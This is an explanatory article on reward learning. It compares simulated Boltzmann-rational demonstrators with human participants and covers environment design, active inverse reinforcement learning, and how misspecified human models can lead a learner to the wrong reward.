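# Simulated Boltzmann demonstrators versus real participants in reward-learning experiments

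## What is a simulated demonstrator, and why do researchers use one?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from their behavior or judgments. The program produces a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or course of action, with higher numbers for what the person likes better. A simulated demonstrator is a second program that takes the person's place while researchers test the first. It has a reward function that the researchers wrote, and it acts roughly as a person with those preferences might. It usually follows a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better options more likely while leaving worse ones possible.

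Researchers often use simulations in place of real participants. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review by Muslimani and Taylor of methods that learn from people's preferences, which found that fewer than half of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with participants other than their own authors.

Suppose a person wants a robot to cross a maze. The short route to the exit runs over a rug, the long route goes round it, and the robot has no information about whether the rug matters. The person can steer the robot to the exit (a demonstration), pick the better of two recorded routes (a comparison), or give a single route a mark out of five (a rating). Learning a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for good behaviour. For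 comparisons and ratings, the stand-in for the person is a scripted teacher, a program that answers the questions using a reward function it already has.

### The Boltzmann formula

At each junction of the maze the person picks a move. Write s for the junction and a for the move. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total reward the person can expect after making that move and choosing as well as possible from then on. A Boltzmann demonstrator makes move a with probability

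P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every move b open at that junction. In short, P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every move is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the program makes only the best moves.

For a choice between two whole routes, or trajectories, A and B, with total rewards R(A) and R(B), the same idea gives

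P(A over B) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (R(A) − R(B)))).

For a given β, the chance of picking each route depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the short route is worth 10 to the person and the detour 9, the difference is 1, and the middle column below shows the chance of picking the better route at each β. The right-hand column shows that chance after multiplying every reward by ten.

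| β | Routes worth 10 and 9 | Routes worth 100 and 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.731 | above 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.993 | above 0.999 |

The people in the middle and right-hand columns want exactly the same things. Ramachandran and Amir observed in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) that multiplying all rewards by a constant multiplies the Q-values by the same constant and leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A value of β therefore means nothing without the scale of the reward, and a β of 1 may describe a far more careful person in one study than in another. This is easy to overlook because many studies never mention β, which amounts to setting it to 1, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022). Some researchers adjust for scale. For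 example, the simulated labeller in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) rescales rewards of different sizes before turning them into probabilities.

β also governs how much the learner reads into what it sees. Say there are two candidate rewards, equally likely at the start. Under one the rug is harmless, so the short route is worth 10 and the detour 9. Under the other, crossing the rug costs 3, so the short route is worth 7 and the detour still 9. The person takes the detour. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 now puts the probability that the rug matters at 54%. With β = 1 the figure is 77%, and with β = 5 it is 99%, all from one walk round a rug.

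Ratings need a slightly different formula. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, treats a rating as the route's reward plus random noise, sorted into bins by cut-off points. If the cut-off between four marks and five is 9.5, a route worth 10 gets five marks with probability 0.62 and a route worth 9 with probability 0.38. The cut-offs can be unevenly spaced, since people seldom space their marks evenly.

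### Where the model came from

The exponential form of the Boltzmann model predates reward learning. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one item over another should not depend on what other items are available. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the model used in robotics back to this axiom. Under the axiom, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its desirability. Letting desirability grow exponentially with reward gives the Luce-Shepard rule, and applying that rule to trajectories gives the Boltzmann model. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that he also drew on Luce, along with Thurstone and Marschak, for his multinomial logit models, which predict choices among separate alternatives.

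Early IRL did not allow for noise in the demonstrator's choices. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. But people are not optimal, and even perfect behaviour fits many rewards, including a useless one that is zero everywhere. Ramachandran and Amir addressed both problems by computing a probability for every candidate reward instead of picking one. They made the likelihood of each move proportional to exp(αQ), and described α, which later papers call β, as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

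A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived an exponential formula in a different way in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a probability distribution over whole routes whose average features, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns, matched those of the demonstrated routes. Of the many distributions that do, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the features require. In this distribution, a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Their demonstrators were real people, 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers whose GPS traces yielded about 13,000 trips. The drivers' true reward was unknown, so Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on trips they had held back. The model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the move-by-move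 formula.

That small gap reflects a real difference between the two formulas. If there are three equally good routes, one with its own corridor from the start and two that share a corridor before they split, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The move-by-move model splits the probability at the first junction, so the lone route gets one half and the others get a quarter each. Ghosal and colleagues use another variant, with a "soft" Q-value that accounts for the person continuing to choose noisily later on. "Boltzmann demonstrator" therefore refers to a small family of programs, and two papers that use one may have simulated somewhat different people.

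Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, then extended the family to almost every kind of feedback. Their method requires the set of options the person was choosing from, even if nobody listed them, and a mapping from each option to something the robot does. With an off switch, for example, the person can press it or leave it alone. Pressing maps to the robot standing still for the rest of the time, and leaving it alone maps to the robot carrying on. Under the formula, a press is then evidence that standing still is better than the robot's plan. Jeon and colleagues work out ten feedback types this way, including physical corrections, spoken instructions and the state in which people have left a room. They also justify the exponential as the description that assumes the least about someone who settles, on average, for an option within some margin ε of the best.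 A wider margin means a lower β.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the formula as the standard model of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a program learns a reward from people's comparisons of a model's outputs, usually with a single fixed β for all comparisons.

### How a simulated experiment runs

The experimenter first chooses a true reward. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the mazes are grids of coloured cells, and the reward is a weighted sum over the colours. A Boltzmann program with that reward and a chosen β then produces behaviour, such as five demonstrations or five answers to comparison questions. The learner receives only this behaviour, not the reward. It updates the probability of each of 1,000 candidate rewards by Bayes' rule, as in the rug example, and averages them into one estimate. Finally,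 the experimenter compares the estimate with the true reward.

In the simplest version, called a well-specified simulation, the learner assumes the same formula and the same β as the program that produced the data. Some simulated tests are not well-specified. For example, Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on one agent that had stopped learning a little short of the best behaviour and another that planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Neither agent drew its moves from the exponential formula.

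There are two common ways to score the estimate. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward:

regret = (true reward of the best plan under the true reward) − (true reward of the best plan under the learned reward).

If the learned reward leads the robot to take a route worth 9 when one worth 10 was available, the regret is 1. Researchers often normalise regret so that they can compare mazes with large and small rewards. Baur and colleagues report a similar measure in which higher is better, a return scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward.

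Reward correlation compares the true and learned rewards directly, ignoring behaviour. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two rewards across the cells or routes of the maze, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and adding a constant to the learned reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change it. Baur and colleagues use a related score, the EPIC distance, which also ignores changes to the reward that cannot alter the best behaviour.

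Regret and correlation can rank learners very differently. If three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0, a learner that estimates 9, 10 and 0 has a correlation of 0.98 with the true values but picks the second-best route, for a regret of 1. A learner that estimates 10, 0 and 9 has no regret, though its correlation is −0.34. If the best route is blocked, this second learner will choose the worthless one. In a milder case from one of Baur and colleagues' grid mazes, the mix of feedback with the smallest EPIC distance reached a return of only 82, while two other mixes reached 100. Low regret in the training maze is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward would work in a different maze.

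### The case for simulating

All these scores require the true reward, which experimenters cannot observe in a human participant. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give this as one of two reasons for using simulations in *Human irrationality*. The other is that experimenters cannot assign people a bias, whereas they can write a program that is short-sighted but otherwise perfectly rational. Chan and colleagues started with the equation an ideal planner uses to value its options and changed one term at a time. This produced planners that were short-sighted, over-optimistic, averse to losses and so on, with each bias adjustable in strength.

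Researchers can also control the noise in simulated feedback. Baur and colleagues gave their learner four kinds of feedback (demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and signals to stop), then gave it a wrong estimate of the noise in one kind and left the rest unchanged. In two grid mazes, the learner kept at least 90% of its usual score when the wrong estimate was for comparisons, ratings or stop signals, but only 38% to 50% when it was for demonstrations. This result would be very hard to obtain with real participants, because a person who is tired or confused while steering is probably tired or confused while rating too.

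Simulated data is also easier to collect in large amounts. Chan and colleagues ran one of their statistical comparisons on more than 800,000 simulated results. Bobu and colleagues, who asked people online to choose a path across a small grid, had 77 usable participants. Simulated runs are repeatable too, since anyone with the code and the random seed can reproduce the same "person". *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* gives ease of experimentation and reproducibility as its reasons for simulating.

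These are good reasons to start with a well-specified simulation. If a method cannot recover a reward from exactly the behaviour it assumes, its mathematics or code is faulty, and it is better to find that out before paying participants. Success is harder to interpret. Baur and colleagues list their use of only synthetic feedback as a limitation, noting that real feedback may be biased, inconsistent or dependent on context.

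### Choosing the maze and choosing the question

Some methods also use environment design, which means choosing or altering the setting so that people who want different things will act differently in it. If a maze has only one corridor, everyone walks down it, and a demonstration reveals nothing about what they think of rugs. Laying the rug across the short route and leaving a slightly longer detour makes the demonstration more informative. Chan and colleagues give a driving example in which a fully rational driver behaves the same way whether they like high speeds or low ones, so watching them in that situation doesn't show which they prefer. The usual baseline is domain randomisation, which draws the settings at random. To judge a maze in advance, the method has to predict what a person with each candidate reward would do there, commonly with the Boltzmann formula. A simulated test may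 therefore use the same formula to choose the maze and to generate the demonstrations in it.

In active query selection, the learner applies the same thinking to its questions, requesting the comparison or demonstration it expects to reveal most about the reward. Asking the person to compare a route over the rug with a route round it is more useful than asking about two nearly identical routes round it. The choice of question also depends on how the learner assumes the person behaves. Jeon and colleagues found that, in the environments they tried, it was best to request demonstrations early on and comparisons later, for fine adjustment. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best order depends on β. If the person is noisy enough, comparisons reveal more than demonstrations, and a learner with the wrong β will ask for the wrong kind of feedback.

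## Who gave the demonstrations in published environment-design and active-learning studies?

In a fixed maze with three goals, a sensible person walks to the nearest one every time, so a hundred demonstrations reveal no more about the other two goals than one does. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) proposed a learner that moves the walls between demonstrations, on the grounds that people's time is scarce and obstacles are easy to move. No people took part in their experiments, and programs gave all the demonstrations.

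### How the learner chooses a maze

In each round, the learner samples candidate rewards from the posterior, which is its probability distribution over rewards given the demonstrations so far. It then picks the maze where it expects to perform worst with its current knowledge, observes a demonstration there, and updates the posterior.

The second step uses regret. The learner doesn't know the true reward, so for a maze T and a plan π it works out the regret under each candidate reward R and averages over the posterior. This average is the Bayesian regret:

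BR(T, π) = average over R of [best total reward in T under R − total reward of π in T under R].

For each maze T, the learner finds the plan π with the smallest Bayesian regret, BR(T, π). It then chooses the maze where this smallest regret is largest, written max_T min_π BR(T, π).

In the rug example, the two possible rewards are equally likely. The short route is worth 10 if the rug is harmless and 7 if it matters, and the detour is worth 9 either way. Planning to take the short route loses nothing in the first case and 2 in the second, an average of 1. Planning to take the detour loses 1 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 0.5. The maze's score is the lower of the two averages, 0.5. If the learner lengthens the detour until it is worth 8.5, each plan loses 0.75 on average, so the maze scores 0.75. A maze with a single corridor scores 0 because there is only one plan.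 Of these three mazes, the learner picks the one with the longer detour, where its best guess loses the most on average.

A maze with every goal walled off also scores about 0, since no plan does much better than any other. Kleine Buening and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the rule avoids mazes that a person couldn't solve. Uncertainty about squares that no good route crosses also has no effect on the score.

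The learner updates the posterior by applying the Boltzmann formula to each move and multiplying the probabilities over all the moves in all the mazes. It can also estimate β along with the reward. If the score falls to zero in every available maze, the average of the candidate rewards gives the best plan in all of them. That guarantee is useful only if the true reward is still among the candidates. The program works with a finite sample of rewards, so a learner that has misread its demonstrations could reach a score of zero even though the true reward is missing from the sample.

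This calculation is too slow for large environments, so Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the posterior there with separate reward estimates, one from each environment visited. The learner then chooses the environment where its combined estimate does worst when judged by the separate ones.

### What the simulations found

The main maze was a grid with three goal squares worth 1 each and strips of lava worth −1 per square. The learner could add, remove or move obstacles, but not goals or lava, and it received two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After six demonstrations across three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner given six demonstrations in one fixed maze found only the nearest goal. Placing obstacles randomly also left goals undiscovered, partly because some random mazes walled the demonstrator in.

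Kleine Buening and colleagues present these results as pictures of example runs, without averages. In a second layout, the chosen mazes similarly revealed all three goals in three rounds, while random mazes had not done so after eight, even with a ban on layouts that walled the demonstrator in. Randomly generated problems with 50 states each provide firmer evidence. Averaged across five such problems and 500 test environments, the chosen environments led to smaller losses over ten rounds than random or fixed ones.

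The control tasks were harder and included a maze with continuous movement and four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each task, Kleine Buening and colleagues made 20 variants for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, by adding walls or changing gravity and the robot's body. The learner received 50 demonstrations, spread over ten variants in the maze and five in the robot tasks. The researchers then trained a new policy on the learned reward in each test variant. The scores below measure that policy by the true reward, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the expert. The ± figures are standard errors. The last column is for GAIL, a method that copies the expert's behaviour in the original environment and does not aim to learn a reward that can be reused elsewhere.

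| Task | Chosen variants | Random variants | Original environment only | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 17 ± 1 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 34 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −6 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 110 ± 1 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | 75 ± 4 |

Choosing the environment variants worked better than drawing them at random in the continuous maze and Swimmer. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the selection method made no clear difference, and the whole improvement over a single environment came from seeing several. Every reward-learning method failed on Ant.

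Even the gains are uncertain. The 18-point lead in the continuous maze is about one and a half times its standard error and comes from five runs. The 16-point lead in Swimmer is a little over one standard error. On the variants available for demonstrations, the leads were 16 points in the maze and 35 in Swimmer, each roughly two standard errors. In one of the 20 maze variants, the agent couldn't move at all. The learner that chose its environments consistently avoided this variant, whereas a random draw would include it about half the time. Some of the lead may therefore come from skipping an environment that any human experimenter would have thrown out.

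### The "human expert"

Kleine Buening and colleagues repeatedly call the demonstrator a human expert, but they write in the appendix that the demonstrator for the mazes was a Boltzmann policy that "uniformly selected an optimal action when there were several".

This description leaves the amount of noise unclear because the appendix gives no β. A Boltzmann program gives equally good moves equal chances at any β, but unless β is infinite, it also makes worse moves some of the time. Suppose the demonstrator stands four steps from a goal on open floor, where two moves lead nearer and two lead away. Rewards in this experiment shrink by 10% for each step of delay, so if the run ends at the goal, the good moves are worth 0.66 and the bad ones 0.53. The program makes a good move 53% of the time with β = 1, barely better than chance, 78% with β = 10, and 99.8% with β = 50. Taken literally, the appendix's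 wording describes a demonstrator with infinite β, which never makes a mistake.

In that case, two demonstrations in the same maze could differ only in how the program broke ties. Every turn towards a goal or away from lava would be reliable evidence, which would help explain why six demonstrations were enough. The experiment does not show how many the learner would need from someone who sometimes took a wrong turn.

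In the control tasks, the experts were reinforcement-learning agents trained on the true reward. On the Swimmer test variants, GAIL scored 110 and simple copying of the expert's moves scored 130. A score above 100 means that the imitator did better than the expert trained for that variant, so the expert can't have been optimal. The control tasks were therefore a somewhat tougher test than a well-specified simulation. But each expert had trained at length in its own variant, with the same settings and number of steps, while a person would be seeing each altered environment for the first time.

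A human demonstrator would also have to wait for the computation. Five rounds of environment design on a robot task took between half a day and a full day on one machine, far too long for one sitting.

### A successor that chooses unsolvable mazes

Two of the same researchers worked on a later method that needs less computation. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) score environments by information instead of regret. For each environment, their learner estimates how much the best behaviour would change if the reward changed slightly. If the reward had only one unknown number, the score would be this sensitivity divided by the total sensitivity of the environments already used. With many unknown numbers, the calculation applies the same idea using matrices. The method favours environments that respond to the parts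 of the reward that are still most uncertain.

This approach has a guarantee that the 2024 method lacks. After a warm-up in which the learner takes the environments in turn, its worst loss over the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. To prove this, Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator follows the "soft" variant of the Boltzmann model and that the learner knows the model's β. If the demonstrator departs from the model, the guarantee has an extra error term proportional to how far the demonstrations fall short of optimal.

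The experiments were well-specified simulations, using exactly the demonstrator that the proof assumes. Each result is an average over 20 runs. In a set of 100 mazes, a version of the learner without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the same worst-case loss as 100 demonstrations collected by taking the mazes in turn.

Villin and colleagues also compared their method with the 2024 one on random problems, using 100 demonstrations and then testing on 1,000 environments that the learner hadn't seen. When the ten training environments differed unevenly from one another, the worst-case loss (multiplied by 100) was 12.6 for the version without the warm-up, 16.5 for the 2024 method and 19.6 for taking turns. When they were evenly diverse, the figures were 2.9, 3.3 and 3.2, so the 2024 method did no better than taking turns. When all the environments revealed the same information, the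 choice made little difference. Environment design therefore helps most when some available environments are much more informative than others, even with a simulated demonstrator that fits the learner's assumptions perfectly.

Villin and colleagues' learner often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had criticised random selection for producing such mazes, which they considered uninformative. The mazes are informative for Villin and colleagues' learner because the simulated demonstrator moves uniformly at random when it can't reach a goal. The learner then infers that all the squares the demonstrator can reach are equally good.

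This inference would be risky with a human demonstrator. Someone shut in a maze might give up and stand still, and the learner would infer that they liked that square. Someone else might keep pushing at the wall nearest a goal, which would make the squares beside that wall look valuable. The experiment cannot show how often people would do either, because its demonstrator was programmed to wander.

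### Other studies, and the nearest test with people

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the earlier methods of Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) and Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) as asking the expert for more demonstrations in particular states. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) let the learner set any task and then give it the expert's complete policy. Nobody could supply that in practice, because they would have to state what they would do in every possible situation. He and Dragan (2021) start with a reward function written by a person. Their program looks for an environment where the function fails, and the person then revises the function. In Kleine Buening, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), the learner and a person act together in a cooperative game, and the learner uses its own policy to shape the person's situation.

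Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) motivated their method in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by the cost of human demonstrations. The method picks scenarios for longer demonstrations, whereas most earlier methods requested one action at a time. They tested it in gridworlds and describe those experiments as groundwork for more general settings.

Two searches of arXiv, covering papers from June 2024 onwards, found no study in which people gave demonstrations in environments that a program had designed to reveal their reward. Such a study may exist among older papers or elsewhere on the web, which the searches did not cover. *CRED* (2026) tested designed environments with people, but the participants compared trajectories instead of giving demonstrations.

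*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test with human demonstrators. Its 26 participants used a joystick to make a simulated robot arm push a cube past an obstacle. A program chose where the cube started. For one group, it began with easy positions near the goal and gradually moved to harder ones. For the other, it used an existing method that requests demonstrations where the robot is most uncertain. Each participant had to give ten successful demonstrations.

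People demonstrated much better when the requests went from easy to hard. They had a median of 5 failed attempts, against 11 in the other group, and took less than half as long. A simulated demonstrator whose skill doesn't depend on the previous request could not have shown this effect. Participants' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly between the groups, but Hou and colleagues suspect that an awkward joystick hid any difference.

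The study has three gaps as a test of environment design for reward learning. The robot already had the true reward, which was 1,000 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for touching an obstacle, so it didn't need to infer one. A program chose the positions for both groups to help the robot learn, and no group received random positions. Only successful demonstrations counted towards the ten, so the learner didn't have to use failures as evidence of what people wanted.

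Hou and colleagues also ran separate experiments with recorded demonstrations. One human expert recorded 60 successful demonstrations for each of four tasks. When the learner made a request, the experimenters supplied the recording, or part of a recording, that best matched it. The movements were human, but the experiments did not test whether a live demonstrator would become tired or confused as the requests jumped from place to place.

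The table below brings these studies together. "Unconfirmed" means that the available descriptions of a study do not establish who responded in its experiments.

| Study | What the learner chooses | Response it requests | Who responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopes and colleagues (2009) | State | Demonstration | Unconfirmed |
| Amin and colleagues (2017) | Task | Complete policy | Unconfirmed |
| Brown and colleagues (2018) | State | Demonstration | Unconfirmed |
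| He and Dragan (2021) | Environment where the current reward fails | Revised reward function | Unconfirmed |
| Kleine Buening, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) | Its own policy in a shared task | Actions in the shared task | Unconfirmed |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues (2024), mazes | Position of obstacles | Two demonstrations per maze | Boltzmann program; 0 people |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues (2024), control tasks | Walls, gravity or body of the robot | 5 or 10 demonstrations per variant | Trained agents; 0 people |
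| Bajgar and colleagues (2025) | Scenario | Longer demonstration | Unconfirmed |
| Hou and colleagues (2025), recordings | Starting position | Demonstration | Recordings of 1 person |
| Hou and colleagues (2025), user study | Starting position | Demonstration | 26 people |
| Villin and colleagues (2026) | Environment from a fixed set | One demonstration per round | Soft Boltzmann program; 0 people |

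### How common are tests with people?

The best available count covers comparisons rather than demonstrations. Muslimani and Taylor (2024) reviewed preference-learning algorithms to find out how often researchers in their field ran user studies, and fewer than half of the algorithms had been tested with outside participants. The review is part of *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on a new algorithm.

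They searched Google for "preference learning", "reinforcement learning from human feedback" and "preference based reinforcement learning", and looked through papers that cited well-known work in the field. They included conference, journal and workshop papers from 2012 to 2024, and left out papers that had appeared only on arXiv, purely theoretical work and anything about large language models or foundation models. For each paper, they recorded whether anyone other than the authors had taken part and, if so, how many.

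Their list has 45 entries, 22 marked yes (49%) and 23 marked no. One paper, by Metcalf and colleagues (2023), appears twice, once as a yes with 40 participants and once as a no. Counting it once gives 22 out of 44 (half) if the yes is correct, or 21 out of 44 (48%) if the no is correct, so "about half" is a safer summary than "fewer than half". The list also includes at least one paper written mainly to provide a benchmark, so it isn't strictly a count of new algorithms.

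Most of the human studies were small. Of the 22 entries marked yes, 18 include a participant count. These counts range from 4 to 143, with a median of 19. Muslimani and Taylor found that only 41% of the studies with outside participants included non-experts, and that none gave enough information about who the participants were.

A "yes" in this review means only that some outsiders took part. The review did not record whether researchers asked people and a scripted teacher the same questions, or whether the method worked as well with people. It also gives no rate for environment design or for learning from demonstrations, where researchers may have had different habits.

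## Why can a method that works on Boltzmann demonstrators fail on people?

A well-specified simulation tests whether the learner's inference recovers the right reward and whether its search finds mazes that help. A method that passes should work on anyone who behaves as the Boltzmann formula predicts. But the simulation can't show whether people behave that way, because the formula generated the simulated data.

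Orsini and colleagues (2021) found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Skalse and Abate expect some mismatch between model and person (misspecification) to remain except perhaps in very narrow settings, because removing it would require a complete account of how preferences turn into behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

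### The inverse crime

An inverse problem involves inferring a cause from its measured effects, such as the shape of a hidden object from the waves it scatters. Researchers in this field call it an "inverse crime" to test a method on data generated by the same model it inverts. *The inverse crime* defines the term as using the same, or very nearly the same, theoretical ingredients to create synthetic data and to invert them. Colton and Kress, who coined the term, warned that the program generating the data should have "no connection to the inverse solver".

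Using the same model to generate the data and to solve the problem may make the method's errors look smaller than they are, a practical objection that *Data driven regularization by projection* (2019) also raises. Any simplification in the solver is also present in the data, so it causes no error in the test.

The mistake is to stop after testing a method on data from the same model it uses. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of methods for mapping electrical conductivity inside a body, treats that test as a natural first step. The next step is to generate data with an independent model, or at least on a much finer mesh (the set of small pieces into which a program divides space). *AdjointFlow* (2026) did this kind of test by training on data from one numerical solver and testing on data from less accurate ones, which changed the simulated measurements by up to 10%.

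Reward learning is also an inverse problem, but changing the solver is harder here. A physicist can do it because both solvers approximate an equation that everyone accepts, and there is no such equation for people. Giving the simulated demonstrator a different β is like changing the mesh, because the program still compares every route and makes random errors.

Environment design makes the problem worse. Its search tends to select mazes where the formula predicts behaviour that reveals a lot about the reward, and in some of those mazes the prediction may be wrong.

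### A route that people overlook

Imagine a maze with two goals, A and B. To find out which one a person prefers, the learner moves a wall, and the only path to A now starts behind a corner. The learner assumes that people go to the goal they prefer 98% of the time. In fact, 40% of those who prefer A overlook the path and go to B. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

The learner starts at even odds and sees the person go to B. By Bayes' rule, it calculates

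P(prefers B | went to B) = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.02) = 98%.

The correct calculation uses the true rate of oversights:

P(prefers B | went to B) = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.40) = 71%.

Out of 100 people, half preferring each goal, 69 would go to B, including 20 who prefer A. The learner would assign a 98% probability to each of the 69 preferring B. Its inferences would be much more accurate for the 31 who go to A, 30 of whom prefer A. In a well-specified simulation, the program would miss the path only 2% of the time, so the learner's 98% would be correct and the test would reveal no problem.

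A second demonstration may provide less evidence than the learner assumes. Suppose the second maze also hides the path to A behind a corner, and the person goes to B again. The learner multiplies the probabilities as though the two trips were independent, but someone who overlooks one such path may well overlook the next. The table shows how sure the learner becomes that the person prefers B, along with the correct figures if the same people miss the path every time and if each oversight is independent of the last.

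| Trips, all to B | Learner's figure | Correct if the same people always miss the path | Correct if oversights are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 71% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.999% | 70% | 94% |

When a person who overlooks the path to A keeps overlooking it, the second and third trips to B add no evidence of a preference for B. The correct probability that the person prefers B drops slightly, because each trip gives someone who prefers B another chance to make a mistake. Choosing B in a maze with the path to A in plain view would add some evidence.

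The learner may choose the less informative of two mazes because its model of people is wrong. Suppose it can use either the maze with the hidden path or a plainer one, where both paths are visible but differ less. In the plainer maze, people go to the wrong goal 10% of the time, and the learner knows this. It expects 0.86 bits of information from the maze with the hidden path and 0.53 from the plainer one, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. It therefore chooses the maze with the hidden path. But people miss that path more often than the learner assumes, and at the true rate the maze yields only 0.34 bits.

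Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study this kind of error, in which the learner is wrong about the options a person was choosing between. Their example is a shopper who notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. If the shopper had bought something the robot thought was unavailable, the robot could tell that its model was wrong. But this purchase fits the model, so the robot sees no sign of the error, as in the maze.

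The harm this does varies widely. Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the routes a person considered and the routes the learner thought they considered, with 24 cases of each. The median regret was zero for every kind, so the mismatch often made no difference to the robot's final plan. The worst kind was when each list contained routes missing from the other and the best route was only on the learner's list. Regret in that kind could be about ten times the maximum for the two most similar kinds. In the extreme case, the person's choice looks to the learner like the worst possible one for the person's true reward, so the learner infers the opposite reward.

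Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mismatches cancel out on average. One condition is that the person would choose the same route from either list. The hidden path breaks this condition, because people who prefer A would take the path if they saw it.

### How much can a small error in the model cost?

A 40% rate of oversights is far above an assumed 2%. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about whether a nearly correct human model leads to a nearly correct reward.

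They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the person makes move a with probability p(a) and the model predicts q(a), the divergence is

KL = Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)),

which is zero when the two agree. The reward depends on some unknown numbers, written together as θ. The learner picks the values that make the demonstrations most likely under its model, and the error is the squared distance between those values and the true ones.

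The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. Hong and colleagues prove that for any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any limit on the divergence between model and person, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation and under every reward, yet whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest possible between any two candidate rewards. Every observed action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from unlucky data.

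The proof constructs such a person to fit a given demonstration. Suppose the demonstration contains a turn of 12.3 degrees. The constructed driver behaves as the model predicts, except that under their true reward they strongly prefer angles within a tiny fraction of a degree of 12.3. This range is so narrow that the divergence barely changes. But the observed turn is now strong evidence for the true reward, and a learner unaware of the quirk may infer a reward at the other end of the scale. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it unlikely to arise in practice. Their proof also doesn't cover grid mazes, where only a few moves are possible.

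The encouraging theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that a learner with the correct model would find exactly one best-fitting reward in the demonstrations, the true one. The second is strong log-concavity: for every situation and move, the logarithm of the move's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. It therefore has a single peak and no flat stretches. This must hold for both the person and the model. Then

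expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the average is over the situations the person actually gets into. With c = 1, a divergence of 0.02 limits the expected squared error to 0.04. With c = 0.1, the limit is 0.4.

The bound depends on c, the smallest curvature over all the candidate rewards. If a Boltzmann person chooses between two routes whose rewards differ by θ, and takes the first with probability p, the curvature is β²p(1 − p). At β = 1, it is 0.25 when the routes are equally good, 0.20 when their rewards differ by 1 and only 0.007 when they differ by 5. The bound therefore becomes very loose if any candidate reward makes one route almost certain to be chosen.

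Log-concavity can fail even in a 3 × 3 maze. Hong and colleagues give an example where moving up is best if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of moving up has two peaks. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound where its assumptions fail could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

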